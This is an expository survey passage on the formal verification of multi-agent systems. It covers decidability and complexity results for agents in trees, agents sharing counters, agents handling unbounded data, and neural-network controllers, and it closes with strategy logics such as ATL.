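A tree of agents is an intermediate case between a row and an unordered group. In a program that scans web pages, for example, a thread that finds a link can start a child thread to scan the linked page, and the child can start its own children. Each thread collects lists of links from its children and passes them to its parent. In *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies*, Delpy, Muscholl and Sutre (2026) study agents that communicate only with their parent and their children. Coverability is undecidable if the tree can have any depth, because a single branch is a row. Two branches can hold the two counters of a counter machine, with a special symbol at the end of each branch to test for zero.

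Limiting the depth makes the problem decidable, but its complexity rises steeply with depth. At depth one, the root is a leader with any number of children, and counting the children in each local state gives an EXPSPACE-complete problem. At depth two, each child has children of its own, so we need to count how many children have each possible collection of grandchildren. This makes the complexity at least Ackermannian, and it increases with further levels.

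A much better restriction is to limit how often an agent switches between communicating with its parent and communicating with its children. Delpy and colleagues call each period between switches a *phase*. A thread in the web example needs three phases, because it receives a link from its parent, exchanges links with its children and then reports back to its parent. For any fixed number of phases, coverability is EXPSPACE-complete whatever the depth of the tree. If the number of phases is part of the input, the problem needs double exponential memory. The check can miss faults in runs that exceed the phase limit, but with a limit of three it misses none in the web example, because no thread needs a fourth phase.

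Roupin studies agents that share counters. All counters start at zero, and any agent can add one, subtract one or test for zero. With no further restriction, it is undecidable whether some agent can reach a given local state. No agent can take sole charge of simulating a counter machine, so the proof makes all participating agents carry out every instruction. With n participants, a counter that should hold v holds n × v, which is zero exactly when v is.

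The problem is easy with a single counter, even with zero tests. It is also solvable in polynomial time with any number of counters if there are no zero tests. Once an agent can add one to a counter without first subtracting from another, any number of extra agents can do the same. That counter can then be as large as necessary, so we can ignore every operation on it and look for the next counter that an agent can increase. With k counters, this takes at most k rounds.

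For a single agent, the same problem without zero tests is EXPSPACE-complete. A single agent has to make enough additions to cover its subtractions, but with unlimited other agents, the others can always make the additions it needs. This depends on the counters' starting values. If a counter starts at 1, only one agent can be the first to subtract from it, so that agent becomes a leader and the problem returns to the harder case. The free lock in the earlier example is a counter of this kind.

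### When more agents make the question easier

In some systems, verification is undecidable for a fixed number of agents but decidable for any number of identical ones. An example is a system whose agents each have a *stack*, an unbounded memory in which only the top item is accessible, and communicate through a shared store without a lock. Two stacks can act as the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, so the problem is undecidable for a fixed number of agents. Hague proved in 2011 that it is decidable for one leader and any number of identical helpers. If one helper can write a value, other helpers can write the same value again at any later time. The leader can't distinguish new messages from repeated ones or tell whether two messages came from the same helper, so it can't use a helper's stack as reliable memory. *On parametrized verification of asynchronous, shared-memory pushdown systems*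 (2016) points out that properties that also refer to the helpers are undecidable in general, because they can single out one helper.

Godbole, Krishna and Meyer (2021), in *Safety Verification of Parameterized Systems under Release-Acquire*, find a similar contrast in a memory model of C++. Under this model, a thread may read an outdated value of a variable unless it has seen evidence of a newer one. Earlier work had shown that safety is undecidable for four particular threads, two of which can use compare-and-swap, an operation that checks a value and replaces it in one indivisible step. Godbole and colleagues prove that checking safety is PSPACE-complete for any number of identical threads without compare-and-swap. If the identical threads can use compare-and-swap, one of them can take a lock with it and set itself apart as a leader, and the problem is undecidable again.

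*Parametric disjunctive timed networks* (André, Jacobs and Lefaucheux, 2026) studies a problem that is undecidable for every fixed number of agents from three upwards, but decidable when the number is unbounded. Each agent has one clock, and its steps can depend on the clock and on whether another agent is currently in a given location. The agents' shared template also contains constants whose values are unknown, such as the length of a timeout. The problem is to decide whether any values of these constants allow an agent to reach an error location.

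The proof for three agents uses their clocks to simulate a two-counter machine. One clock marks the time, and the other two hold the counters. If an agent misses the right moment for a step, it gets stuck, and so do the other two as they wait for it, so only a correct simulation can reach the error location. With a fixed number of agents above three, the template first sends the surplus agents to dead ends and checks that the last one has arrived.

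If the number of agents is not fixed, the template can't account for all the surplus agents. One agent may miss its step and stay in place forever, while another takes the step on time. The stuck agent then signals to the others at the wrong times, so they can reach the error location without a correct simulation. Undecidability returns if the template can force agents to leave a location within a time limit, or if the question is whether *all* agents can reach a location, because either condition excludes runs in which an agent stays stuck.

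Verification for an unbounded number of agents determines whether some number of agents leads to an error. If no number does, the system is safe with, for example, three agents. An engineer who wants to verify exactly three agents can therefore run the procedure for any number instead. This check is sound, but it will reject some systems that are safe with three agents and fail only with more.

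## What happens when agents can receive and store unlimited data?

Most of the agents considered so far had finitely many local states and exchanged messages from a short list. An auctioneer that accepts any whole number as a bid has infinitely many possible inputs and, if it stores bids, infinitely many local states. Whether verification is still possible depends on how many values the agents store and what they can do with them.

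### An auction in four versions

Suppose the auctioneer compares each bid with a reserve price of 100, accepts or rejects it, and then discards the number. Bids of 100 and 5,000 have the same effect, and so do bids of 3 and 99. We can therefore replace the infinitely many bids with two inputs, "low" and "high". Every run of the auction corresponds to a run of this finite model and vice versa, so ordinary model checking on the finite model gives the right answer for the auction.

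Now suppose the auctioneer detects ties by storing bids and testing whether a new one equals any of them. Two classes of input are no longer enough, but the actual numbers still don't matter. If we swap 120 and 350 wherever they occur in a run, every test gives the same result. The finite model only needs to record which of the stored values are equal. There are five possibilities for three stored values and 115,975 for ten. If the agents also test for particular numbers, such as a bid of exactly 100, the model must also record which stored values equal those numbers.

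*Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (2013) proves that a system of agents that read and write structured data always has a finite abstraction if the system is *bounded*. Bounded here means that there is a limit on how many different values a global state can contain. Infinitely many values can still occur during a run, because the agents can overwrite old ones.

In an ascending auction, the auctioneer has to compare bids by size, because each bid must be higher than the last. The finite model therefore records the order of the stored values. Three values can be ordered in 13 ways, including ties. If bids are whole numbers, order alone is not enough, because it would allow any number of different bids between 100 and 103, where only two fit. For reachability, we only need to treat each whole number from zero to the largest one that appears in the program as a separate case. Above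 that, we can always spread out the bids of a finite run to make room for more.

This doesn't work for liveness. In a descending auction, each price must be a lower whole number than the last, so the prices eventually run out and the auction ends. But the finite model has a loop in which the price falls for ever, so a model checker would wrongly report that the auction may never end. *A Generic Framework for Reasoning about Dynamic Networks of Infinite-State Processes* (2009) notes that the positive results for logics over infinite data had mostly been limited to equality, and sometimes an ordering.

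Finally, suppose the auctioneer keeps an account for each of two bidders, can add or subtract one unit at a time, and can test whether an account is empty. The accounts can serve as the counters of a two-counter machine, so reachability is undecidable in general, and no algorithm can construct an exact finite model for every such auction. An infinite input space is not an obstacle by itself, since this auctioneer needs no outside input, while the one that only compared bids with 100 had infinitely many possible inputs and was easy to verify. Without the test for an empty account, coverability is decidable again, because a larger balance never blocks a payment and the backward search from the bad states works.

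### Predicate abstraction

A finite model may be enough to prove one particular property, even if the agents calculate with numbers. *Predicate abstraction* builds such a model by replacing the values of variables with the truth values of a few statements about them, called predicates. For example, the model may record only whether x > y for two integers x and y (Clarke, Talupur and Veith, *Environment Abstraction for Parameterized Verification*).

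Consider an ascending auction in which h is the highest bid so far and starts at the reserve price of 100. The auctioneer repeats three instructions:

1. Receive a bid and store it as b.
2. If b > h, continue with instruction 3. Otherwise, go back to instruction 1.
3. Set h to b and go back to instruction 1.

To prove that h never falls below 100, we start with the single predicate h ≥ 100. An abstract state consists of the current instruction and the truth value of the predicate, so there are at most six. The model has a step from one abstract state to another if some real state in the first has a step to a real state in the second. Every run of the auction therefore has a counterpart in the model, so if the model never reaches a bad state, neither does the auction.

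However, an alarm may be false. At instruction 3 the model contains no information about b, so it allows b to be 50 and h to fall below 100. Each step of this abstract run is possible for some values, but no values allow all the steps in succession. We can confirm this with an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers or other data. No values satisfy the formula for this run, which requires that h ≥ 100, b > h, the new h equals b, and the new h is below 100.

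We can also use the contradiction to refine the model. We split the formula just before instruction 3 and look for a *Craig interpolant*, a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second and uses only variables that occur in both. One such statement is b ≥ 100. If we add it as a predicate, the model has at most 12 abstract states, and a bid below 100 can no longer pass the test at instruction 2. Model checking now proves the property for any number of bids of any size.

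Refinement doesn't always end. Suppose an auctioneer increases two counters x and y together, later decreases them together, and stops when x is zero. To prove that y is then also zero, a refinement procedure might add the predicates x = 1 and y = 1, then x = 2 and y = 2, and so on forever, although the single predicate x = y would be enough. No method can find suitable predicates in every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

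In *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction against ATLK Specifications*, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn use an SMT solver to generate predicates for multi-agent systems automatically. Their method can also refute a property without first checking whether an alarm is real. To do this, it distinguishes steps that *may* happen, because at least one real state in a group allows them, from steps that *must* be possible, because every real state in the group allows them. A property can then be true, false or undefined in the abstract model. A true or false result also holds in the original system, but an undefined result doesn't settle whether the property is true there.

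In *Agent-based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn add a refinement step for undefined results. Their algorithm looks for an abstract state where a formula is undefined although all the smaller formulas it depends on have definite values. The cause must then be how the model groups the real states, so the algorithm uses interpolants to find new predicates for splitting the groups. In an auction with infinitely many states, this let them verify properties they could not check with the initial abstraction.

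### Unlimited agents with unlimited variables

We can't list predicates for each bidder when the number of bidders is unlimited, so Clarke and colleagues describe the whole system in relation to one agent. Their model records where this agent is in its program and which kinds of other agents exist. For a bidder, it might record whether any other active bidder has made a higher bid. Two possible relations between agents' data and four positions in the program give eight such yes/no facts, however many agents there are.

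Clarke and colleagues used this method on the bakery algorithm, in which agents that want to use a shared resource take numbered tickets and the agent with the lowest number goes first. Ticket numbers can grow without limit. The method automatically verified a safety property and a liveness property for any number of agents, assuming that an agent can examine all the others in one indivisible step. The method is sound but not complete, meaning that any property it verifies holds, but it can fail to verify some properties that hold.

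*Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) combines predicate abstraction with cutoffs. It illustrates the method with a version of the trains and tunnel in which variables have infinite domains. According to *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020), the procedure computes the abstract system, then tests whether a certain relation between the agents and their environment guarantees a cutoff. If it does, the result is correct for any number of agents. Otherwise, the procedure stops without a result.

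Felli and colleagues represent each variable as an array with one cell per agent and no fixed length, rather than using cutoffs. A formula such as "there are two different agents in the tunnel" can then describe infinitely many bad states. Their method runs a backward search on such formulas instead of vectors, and at each step an SMT solver checks whether the search has reached an initial state or run out of new states.

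The guarantees depend on how the agents take turns:

- If any non-empty group of agents may act at each step, the search never gives a wrong answer and finds every fault, but it may run for ever on a safe system. Felli and colleagues call this sound and complete, although a verifier that is complete in the sense used so far would also have to certify every safe system.
- If every agent that can act has to act, a verdict of "safe" is still reliable, but an alarm may be false. This rule imposes a condition on all agents, and the method can only approximate such conditions, which allows runs in which some agents drop out.

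With the more flexible turn-taking, the search is certain to stop if the conditions are *local*, meaning they never compare different agents' variables. "Some agent has bid 100" is local, but "two agents have made the same bid" is not, so the guarantee does not extend to detecting ties. The agents also have only finitely many local states, and Felli and colleagues leave infinite data to future work.

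In the main example, any number of robots try to reach a target through one of two waypoints, A and B. A cannon can block one waypoint at a time with an electromagnetic pulse or fire at the robots there, and snow may block some of the paths. The program took 2.7 seconds on a 2015 laptop to find a successful attack, in which the robots move to A while the pulse covers B, then continue to the target. This attack works only if the cannon is badly controlled. A careful defence plan works if every agent that can take part in an action must do so, because each shot then destroys all the robots at the waypoint. The plan fails under the more flexible rule, which guarantees only that each shot hits at least one robot.

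### Identifiers that are never reused

Testing for equality was harmless when the number of stored values was limited, but there is no limit when an unlimited number of agents each store a value. In *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data*, Abdulla, Atig and colleagues (2026) study systems with any number of identical agents, which have a few local registers each and communicate through a few shared ones. A register can hold any value from an infinite set. The agents can copy values, test them for equality and receive new values from outside. The question is whether any agent can reach a given instruction.

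The answer depends on whether the values that agents receive are *fresh*, meaning that each differs from all earlier ones and from every constant in the program. Bidder numbers that an auction house never reuses are an example.

| Values received | Registers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| any | any number | PSPACE-complete |
| fresh | one shared, any number of local ones | PSPACE-complete |
| fresh | one local, any number of shared ones | decidable, at least Ackermannian |
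| fresh | two shared and two local | undecidable |

If values can repeat, an agent can have doubles that receive the same value, as in groups that meet only in pairs. Whatever an agent writes to a shared register, a double can write there again at any later time, which makes the problem much easier. Fresh values rule out doubles because no two agents ever receive the same value.

The agents are identical and have no fixed neighbours, so the undecidability proof uses fresh values as their identities. The agents first choose a leader. Each candidate writes its identity in the first of two shared registers if that register is empty, marks the second if it is unmarked, and then checks that the first still holds its identity. At most one candidate can pass all three tests. The leader then arranges other agents in a chain, in which each agent stores its own identity in one local register and its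 successor's in the other. Each agent in the chain also holds one message, so the chain acts as a queue of unlimited length. Reachability is undecidable for a finite-state machine with such a queue.

An agent with a single local register can't store both numbers. A group of such agents can still simulate unreliable counters, which may lose some of their value. To set a counter to zero, the leader replaces a shared "phase number" with a fresh one, which invalidates every unit that an agent recorded under the old number. The test for zero therefore resets the counter instead of checking its value. Reachability is decidable for machines with unreliable counters of this kind, but its complexity is Ackermannian, which is why the problem with one local register is so hard.

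In the undecidable case, an engineer can still ignore the requirement that values be fresh and use the PSPACE procedure. The procedure then covers every run with fresh values as well as runs in which values repeat, so a verdict of "safe" is correct. An alarm may be false if the fault occurs only when two agents receive the same number.

### Agents that join and leave

In all these systems, the number of agents can be arbitrarily large but stays the same throughout a run. *Verification of Unbounded Client-Server Systems with Distinguishable Clients* (Phawade, Sheerazuddin and Prince, 2026) models a server whose clients can come and go, like bidders in an online auction. Each client receives a fresh identifier when it enters and permanently gives it up when it leaves. The main example is an automated car park, with properties such as "every car that requests a space eventually leaves, with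 or without having parked". The paper's logic can describe how any one client behaves over time but can't compare two clients.

The model allows any number of clients, but the check covers only fixed numbers of clients and steps. The experiments used a bound of 5, and checking each property of the car park took less than half a second. Abdulla and colleagues prove their result for one local register by translating the problem into coverability for the same type of model, a Petri net whose tokens carry identifiers. Coverability is decidable for these nets, so many safety properties of the car park can in principle be checked for any number of clients, although the worst case requires an enormous amount of computation.

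In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) allow agents to join or leave at any moment. They assume that only finitely many different agents join during a run, but they set no limit on the number. To reduce this to the case where the number of agents is fixed, they add two local states to the agent template, one for agents that have not yet joined and one for agents that have left. A run that n agents join then corresponds to a run with n agents from the start, so verifying the new template for every n also verifies the open system.

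Kouvaros and colleagues assume that only finitely many agents will ever exist, which they argue is true of physical systems. The assumption makes no difference to safety, since a violation takes only finitely many steps. It can matter for liveness, because it excludes runs in which an endless stream of newcomers keeps overtaking a waiting agent. Their method does cover runs in which the same few agents keep overtaking the waiting agent.

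The problem is undecidable in general, even with this assumption. The agents can represent unreliable counters, which lose value whenever an agent leaves. No algorithm can always determine whether a machine with such counters eventually halts from every starting state. Kouvaros and colleagues identify a decidable class of systems, called *collective*, in which an agent's next state can depend on which actions occur in a round, but not on how many agents perform them or which agents they are. This class includes some robot swarms but not mutual exclusion, which requires that only one agent enters.

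They offer a sound procedure for agents that take turns, as in the tunnel example, but it may end without a result. The procedure can use a cutoff for the original template if newcomers must wait for an action that all agents perform together, after which the newcomers are in the same state as everyone else. Without such a condition, a cutoff for the closed system may be wrong for the open one.

In this version of the tunnel, the program confirmed that two trains can never be inside at the same time, even if trains join and leave the system. It also showed that a signal can stay red forever, because if a train leaves the system while it is in the tunnel, the controller gets no message that the tunnel is free. An auction can get stuck in the same way if the auctioneer waits for payment from a winner who has already left.

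## What can be verified when the agents are neural networks?

In the systems so far, people wrote the agents' rules. A *neural network* instead computes its output with a long formula whose constants, the *parameters*, are set by training on data. Its inputs are usually real numbers, so even a small range contains infinitely many possible inputs. The auctioneer who only compared bids with 100 was easy to verify because two groups of bids covered every case. Many neural networks also sort their inputs into finitely many groups, though usually far more than two.

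A *feed-forward* network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Two units by hand

Suppose a neural network controls a robot that follows another robot along a track. The input x is the gap between them, from 0 to 10 metres, and the output y is how far the follower moves in the next second. The network has two units, A = ReLU(x − 2) and B = ReLU(x − 6), and its output is y = A − B. We want to prove that the follower never moves further than the gap, which means that y − x is never positive.

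Each unit is either on (positive) or off (zero), which gives three cases:

- If x is at most 2, both units are off and y = 0.
- If x is between 2 and 6, only A is on and y = x − 2.
- If x is at least 6, both are on and y = (x − 2) − (x − 6) = 4.

B can't be on while A is off, because x would have to be both above 6 and below 2. In each of the other three cases, y − x is linear, so its largest value is at one end of the range for that case. The largest values are 0, −2 and −2, which proves the property for every real number x from 0 to 10.

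With more inputs, the ranges become regions with flat sides, and linear programming finds the largest value in each region in polynomial time. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that an algorithm can decide whether any statement that combines ReLU networks with linear inequalities and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" is true. Such statements can say, for example, that small changes to an image never change its classification, or that a small network always gives the same answer as a larger one. But nobody can state in this way that a network recognises dogs, because that would take a formula for which images show a dog.

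Verification is difficult because a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ regions, one for each combination of units being on or off, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred units. Deciding whether some input violates a property is NP-complete. It is in NP because a single linear program can check a guess of which units are on. It is NP-hard because a network can evaluate logical formulas. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 0 when all three are false and 1 otherwise, so it computes "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". The sum of k such clauses is k exactly when all of them are true. Inputs can also be fractions, but we can restrict each input x to 0 or 1 by adding the output ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5 and requiring it to be zero. The network can then produce a sum of k with all the extra outputs at zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

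Proving that no violation exists is *coNP-complete*, which means that the opposite problem, deciding whether a violation exists, is NP-complete. An input that causes a violation is a short proof that one exists, but there may be no short proof that none exists.

### A network in a loop

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies a single agent without memory. At each step, a ReLU network takes the environment's state as input and outputs an action. The environment then moves to one of finitely many possible next states, which depend on the action. The environment's rules, like the network, are *piecewise linear*, meaning linear on each of finitely many regions.

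Ten passes through this loop are equivalent to one network ten times as deep. Checking that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps is therefore coNP-complete, like checking the network alone. But Akintunde and colleagues prove that reachability is undecidable when the number of steps has no limit, even for a deterministic environment with a single initial state.

As with counter machines, two numbers replace a Turing machine's tape, but here they are real numbers. For example, 0.1011 represents cells that hold 1, 0, 1 and 1. The cell nearest the head holds a 1 if the number is at least 0.1. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting its digit removes that cell, and dividing by 10 makes room for a new one. These operations are piecewise linear, so one pass through the loop can carry out one step of the machine. Either the network or the environment can perform them.

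A single pass is easy to analyse, but each pass can split the regions left by the one before, so over unlimited time there may be no finite list of regions that covers all cases. Real computers round their numbers, which makes the problem decidable in principle, but even two 64-bit numbers have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, too many to check one by one.

Akintunde and colleagues also consider *branching-time* properties, such as "whatever happens in the next step, some continuation is safe two steps later". With a limit on the number of steps, verifying these properties is PSPACE-hard. They prove an upper bound of coNExpTime, which means that if a property fails, the failure has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Refuting the claim that a safe continuation exists requires following every continuation, and with b possible next states at each step, there are bᵏ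 continuations after k steps.

They tested their program on an aircraft collision avoidance system that advises the pilot once a second to climb, descend or do neither. The system has nine networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, and each network has five layers of 20 units. The pilot can respond with one of three accelerations. Another aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the property is that the two are more than 100 feet apart in height after k seconds. If the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, the property holds for every k up to six. At 22.5 feet per second, the program found a violation at k = 3 in 1.7 seconds. The system advises climbing each time, but the descent slows too late. This is not a near-collision, because the aircraft are still 22 seconds from meeting horizontally.

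### Four methods

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) combines four methods, which we can try on the two robots. Suppose the leading robot moves at w metres per second, where w ranges from 0 to 4. The next gap is then x − y + w.

*Bound propagation* computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. If the gap is between 2 and 10, A is between 0 and 8 and B is between 0 and 4. The method therefore puts the output A − B between −4 and 8, and the next gap between −6 and 18. This takes almost no time, but it ignores that A and B depend on the same x. The output is actually between 0 and 4, and the next gap is between 2 and 10. The computed ranges are sound because they include every state that can occur, but here they are too wide to rule out a collision, and they can widen with every step.

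*Mixed-integer linear programming* represents each unit exactly, with the help of a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. For a unit a = ReLU(z), where z is between a negative number l and a positive number u, it uses four inequalities:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the inequalities force a to equal z, and if δ is 0, they force a to be zero. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the inequalities for all units and steps but violate the property. It sets the switches δ one by one and abandons a partial setting as soon as linear programming shows that it can't lead to a solution. If the solver rules out every setting, the property holds.

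Bound propagation can make this search much shorter by fixing switches in advance. If the gap is between 2 and 10, x − 2 is never negative, so A needs no switch. The output is then x − 2 − B, so the next gap is 2 + B + w, which is at least 2 because neither B nor w is negative.

The solver can refute a claim that an event eventually happens by finding a *repeating run*, which returns to exactly the same state before the event happens. For example, if the gap is 2 and the leading robot stands still, the follower also stands still and the gap remains 2, which refutes the claim that the follower eventually moves. If the solver finds no repeating run, the claim may still be false, because the state may never repeat, as when the gap halves every second.

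A proof that something holds at all times needs an *inductive invariant*, here a set of states that contains the initial ones and that no step leaves. Hosseini and colleagues look for one in two ways. The first is to search forwards from the initial states until nothing new appears, as with the trains. If the gap starts at 10, it is between 6 and 10 after one second, and between 2 and 10 after two seconds. The third second adds no new values, so the search can stop, having proved that the gap never falls below 2. The second way is to start from all conceivable states and compute where the system could be after each step. If all these states are safe from some step onwards, only the earlier steps need to be checked from the real initial states. Neither search is certain to end, so the program returns "unknown" if it has no answer after a set number of rounds.

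### Agents with memory

A *recurrent* network passes a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. If its input can be a text of any length, verification is undecidable even without an environment. In Bollig's proof, the hidden state holds the probability of each state of a randomised finite-state machine, updated with every letter of the text. No algorithm can always determine whether some text makes the probability of a final state reach a given threshold, and so the same is true of the network's output.

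Hosseini and colleagues proved that some properties of recurrent agents hold for unlimited time. In one test, an agent has to balance a pole on a cart. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, their program proved for each of four angles that the pole always stays within that angle, taking about 12 seconds or less each time. For a network with the same number of units in a single layer, two of the four checks were still unfinished after 10,000 seconds. Difficulty therefore depends on the particular network as well as its size. The proofs use a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics, so they apply to a real cart only if the approximation error is small enough not to matter.

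Another test concerned a spacecraft's angle during landing and used a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. Checking the tenth step took 396 to 553 seconds, 3.5 to 4 times faster than the 1,392 to 2,241 seconds the best earlier method took, although the paper describes the gain at later steps as about an order of magnitude. The only test with several agents had groups of two and four agents moving towards landmarks, with each agent controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of eight units. The program checked up to nine steps, and the run time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

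### Any number of neural agents

Systems of partly neural agents can be verified without fixing the number of agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) studies identical agents that perceive their surroundings with a neural network and choose actions with an ordinary program. As in the collective systems described earlier, an agent's next state can depend on which actions occur in a round, but not on which agents perform them or how many do.

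A property of m agents can be checked by keeping those agents as they are and replacing all the others with a single abstract agent. This agent records only which local states are occupied by at least one of the agents it replaces. A property of the form "in every run, these m agents are alive after k steps" holds for any number of agents if and only if it holds in both this abstract system and the system with just m agents. For a property that only requires some suitable run to exist, the procedure checks systems of increasing size, up to the first one that can match the abstract system for k steps. Both procedures are sound and complete, but only for properties with a limit on the number of steps.

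The example is a colony of agents that needs guarding. Each agent starts with a health of 3 and can have at most 4. Guarding costs 2 and resting restores 1, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. The program found that two agents on their own can both survive two steps but not three. We can confirm this by hand. They have to take turns guarding, which leaves each with a health of 2 after two steps, so whoever guards next dies. With three or more agents in the colony, two given agents can survive for at least five steps, the longest period tested.

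The checks were slow even though the network had only two layers of four units. With six agents, the program took 18 seconds to check three steps and more than an hour to check four. Using the abstract system avoids having to check every size, but checking it also exceeded the one-hour limit for some numbers of steps, even with only two or three agents kept as they were.

### Estimating how often an agent goes wrong

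Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace proof with an estimate. An agent with memory may act differently in the same place depending on how it got there. They estimate what share of its possible hidden states would lead to a bad action, such as steering into an obstacle. Computing this share exactly is *#P-hard*, which means at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula rather than finding one. Their method has three steps:

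1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which situations.
2. Train a classifier on these records to recognise whether a hidden state can occur in a given situation.
3. Draw hidden states at random, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to the bad action.

About 10,400 accepted samples are enough to keep the sampling error within two percentage points with a probability of 99.95 per cent, whatever the network's size. For a network with four recurrent units in a small grid, sampling with the classifier gave an estimate of 1.42 per cent in 0.03 seconds, while an exact calculation gave 1.44 per cent in 223 seconds. Without the classifier, sampling gave 24 per cent, because most of the hidden states drawn could never occur. With 12 units and a larger grid, the exact method did not finish within 45 minutes, while sampling with the classifier again took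 a fraction of a second.

These estimates are much weaker than proofs. In the larger grid, the estimate was 0.79 per cent with a margin of 2.61 percentage points, so the true share could be zero or more than 3 per cent. The margin also holds only if the classifier is as accurate on randomly drawn hidden states as on its test data. Some hidden states occur far more often than others, so the share of states that lead to a bad action can differ from how often the agent takes that action in use. Marzari and Marchesini also applied the method to pairs of agents that push a box together, but it assesses each agent separately and reports the worse result. It doesn't examine how one agent's mistake affects the other over time.

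### The distance to language models

The parameter counts in this table follow from the layer sizes, and the times are for some of the largest checks that finished.

| Work | Parameters | Agents | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues, aircraft | 17,541 in nine networks | 1 | 6 | 13 minutes |
| Hosseini and colleagues, landing | about 3,400 | 1 | 10 | 7 to 9 minutes |
| Kouvaros and colleagues, colony | 38 | any number | 5 | 37 minutes |
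| Marzari and Marchesini, box pushing | over 3,000 per agent | 2 | 1 decision | 0.05 seconds (estimate only) |

Bollig calls scalability an essential criterion for verification methods because neural networks can have millions of parameters, far more than any network in the table has. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, about ten million times as many as the nine aircraft networks together. A language model also runs its network once for every token it writes, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps, whereas the longest check in the table covers ten.

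Language models also use functions that are not piecewise linear. One of them, *softmax*, uses the exponential function to turn a list of numbers into probabilities, so the argument from finitely many linear regions no longer applies. Bollig shows that for networks with certain common functions based on exponentials and logarithms, verification is decidable only if an algorithm can decide every first-order statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials. The question of whether such an algorithm exists goes back to Alfred Tarski, and Bollig describes it as open.

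## Can one verify what a group of agents could achieve by choice?

The agents considered so far follow given rules, but bidders and players choose their actions. A *strategy* is a rule that selects an agent's action in every situation it may face, and a *coalition* is a group of agents that pick their strategies together. To verify what a coalition could achieve, we ask whether it has strategies that force an outcome whatever the other agents do. Such strategies may exist even if the agents never find them, and what agents learn to do is a separate problem.

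### A game with full information

Suppose two robots have to catch a crate that will fall from chute A or chute B. A dispatcher chooses the chute, and a lamp above it lights up for one step. Then the lamp goes out, the crate falls, and each robot goes to one of the chutes. They catch the crate if both go to the correct chute, and otherwise it breaks. The game has seven states: start, lamp A, lamp B, falling A, falling B, caught and broken.

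Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced a language for claims about such games, known as ATL. One of its formulas is

⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩ ◇ caught

In words, robots 1 and 2 have a strategy that guarantees they eventually catch the crate, whatever the dispatcher does. Older temporal logics can express only that some run leads to a catch or that every run does. Alur and colleagues give the example of a memory protocol that should never permanently block a processor from a memory cell. Engineers had specified this by requiring that access always remain possible, which is true even if a processor gets access only when all the others cooperate. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access on its own.

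If all agents always see the global state, we can check the formula by working backwards from the goal. We add a state to the winning set if the coalition has a joint move there that leads into the set no matter how the other agents move.

1. The set starts with "caught".
2. We add falling A and falling B, because both robots can go to the correct chute.
3. We add lamp A and lamp B, which each have only one next state, already in the set.
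4. We add the start, because both of the dispatcher's choices lead into the set.
5. The only state left is "broken", which leads only to itself, so the calculation stops.

The formula is therefore true at the start. For robot 1 alone it is false, because robot 2 can always go to the wrong chute, and the set never grows beyond "caught". The calculation also produces a strategy, which is to move to a state that joined the set earlier. It depends only on the current state, so the robots need no memory.

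The calculation takes time linear in the size of the game, where size includes every combination of moves in every state. An extended language, ATL*, allows goals that combine several temporal conditions, such as "if requests keep arriving, every request is answered". Checking ATL* goals takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

*Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) extends ATL to any number of interchangeable agents, who may come and go. The next state depends only on how many agents perform each action. In one example, defenders and attackers of a fortress split up among its three entrances every day, and the fortress falls if all three are lost. Suppose an entrance is lost if it has fewer than two defenders, or if it has fewer than ten and the attackers there outnumber them. Nine defenders, three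 at each entrance, can hold out forever against up to 11 attackers, but 12 attackers can win by sending four to each entrance. Ten defenders can hold out against any number of attackers by all guarding the same entrance.

An algorithm can find such thresholds because each round of the backward calculation can be written as a statement in Presburger arithmetic, the language of whole numbers with addition and comparison, and an algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. The game must have finitely many states. It counts the agents again at each step and stores no totals, so the agents can't serve as the counters of a counter machine.

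### What agents observe and remember

Now suppose the robots can see the lamp but not the crate. The states falling A and falling B then look the same to them. A robot without memory has to do the same thing in both states, so the dispatcher can always make it fail. A robot that remembers the lamp can still go to the correct chute.

An agent has *perfect recall* if its action can depend on everything it has observed since the start. Its strategy must still prescribe the same action after any two histories that gave it the same observations. If only robot 1 can see the lamp, perfect recall doesn't help, because robot 2 observes the same thing whichever chute the dispatcher picks.

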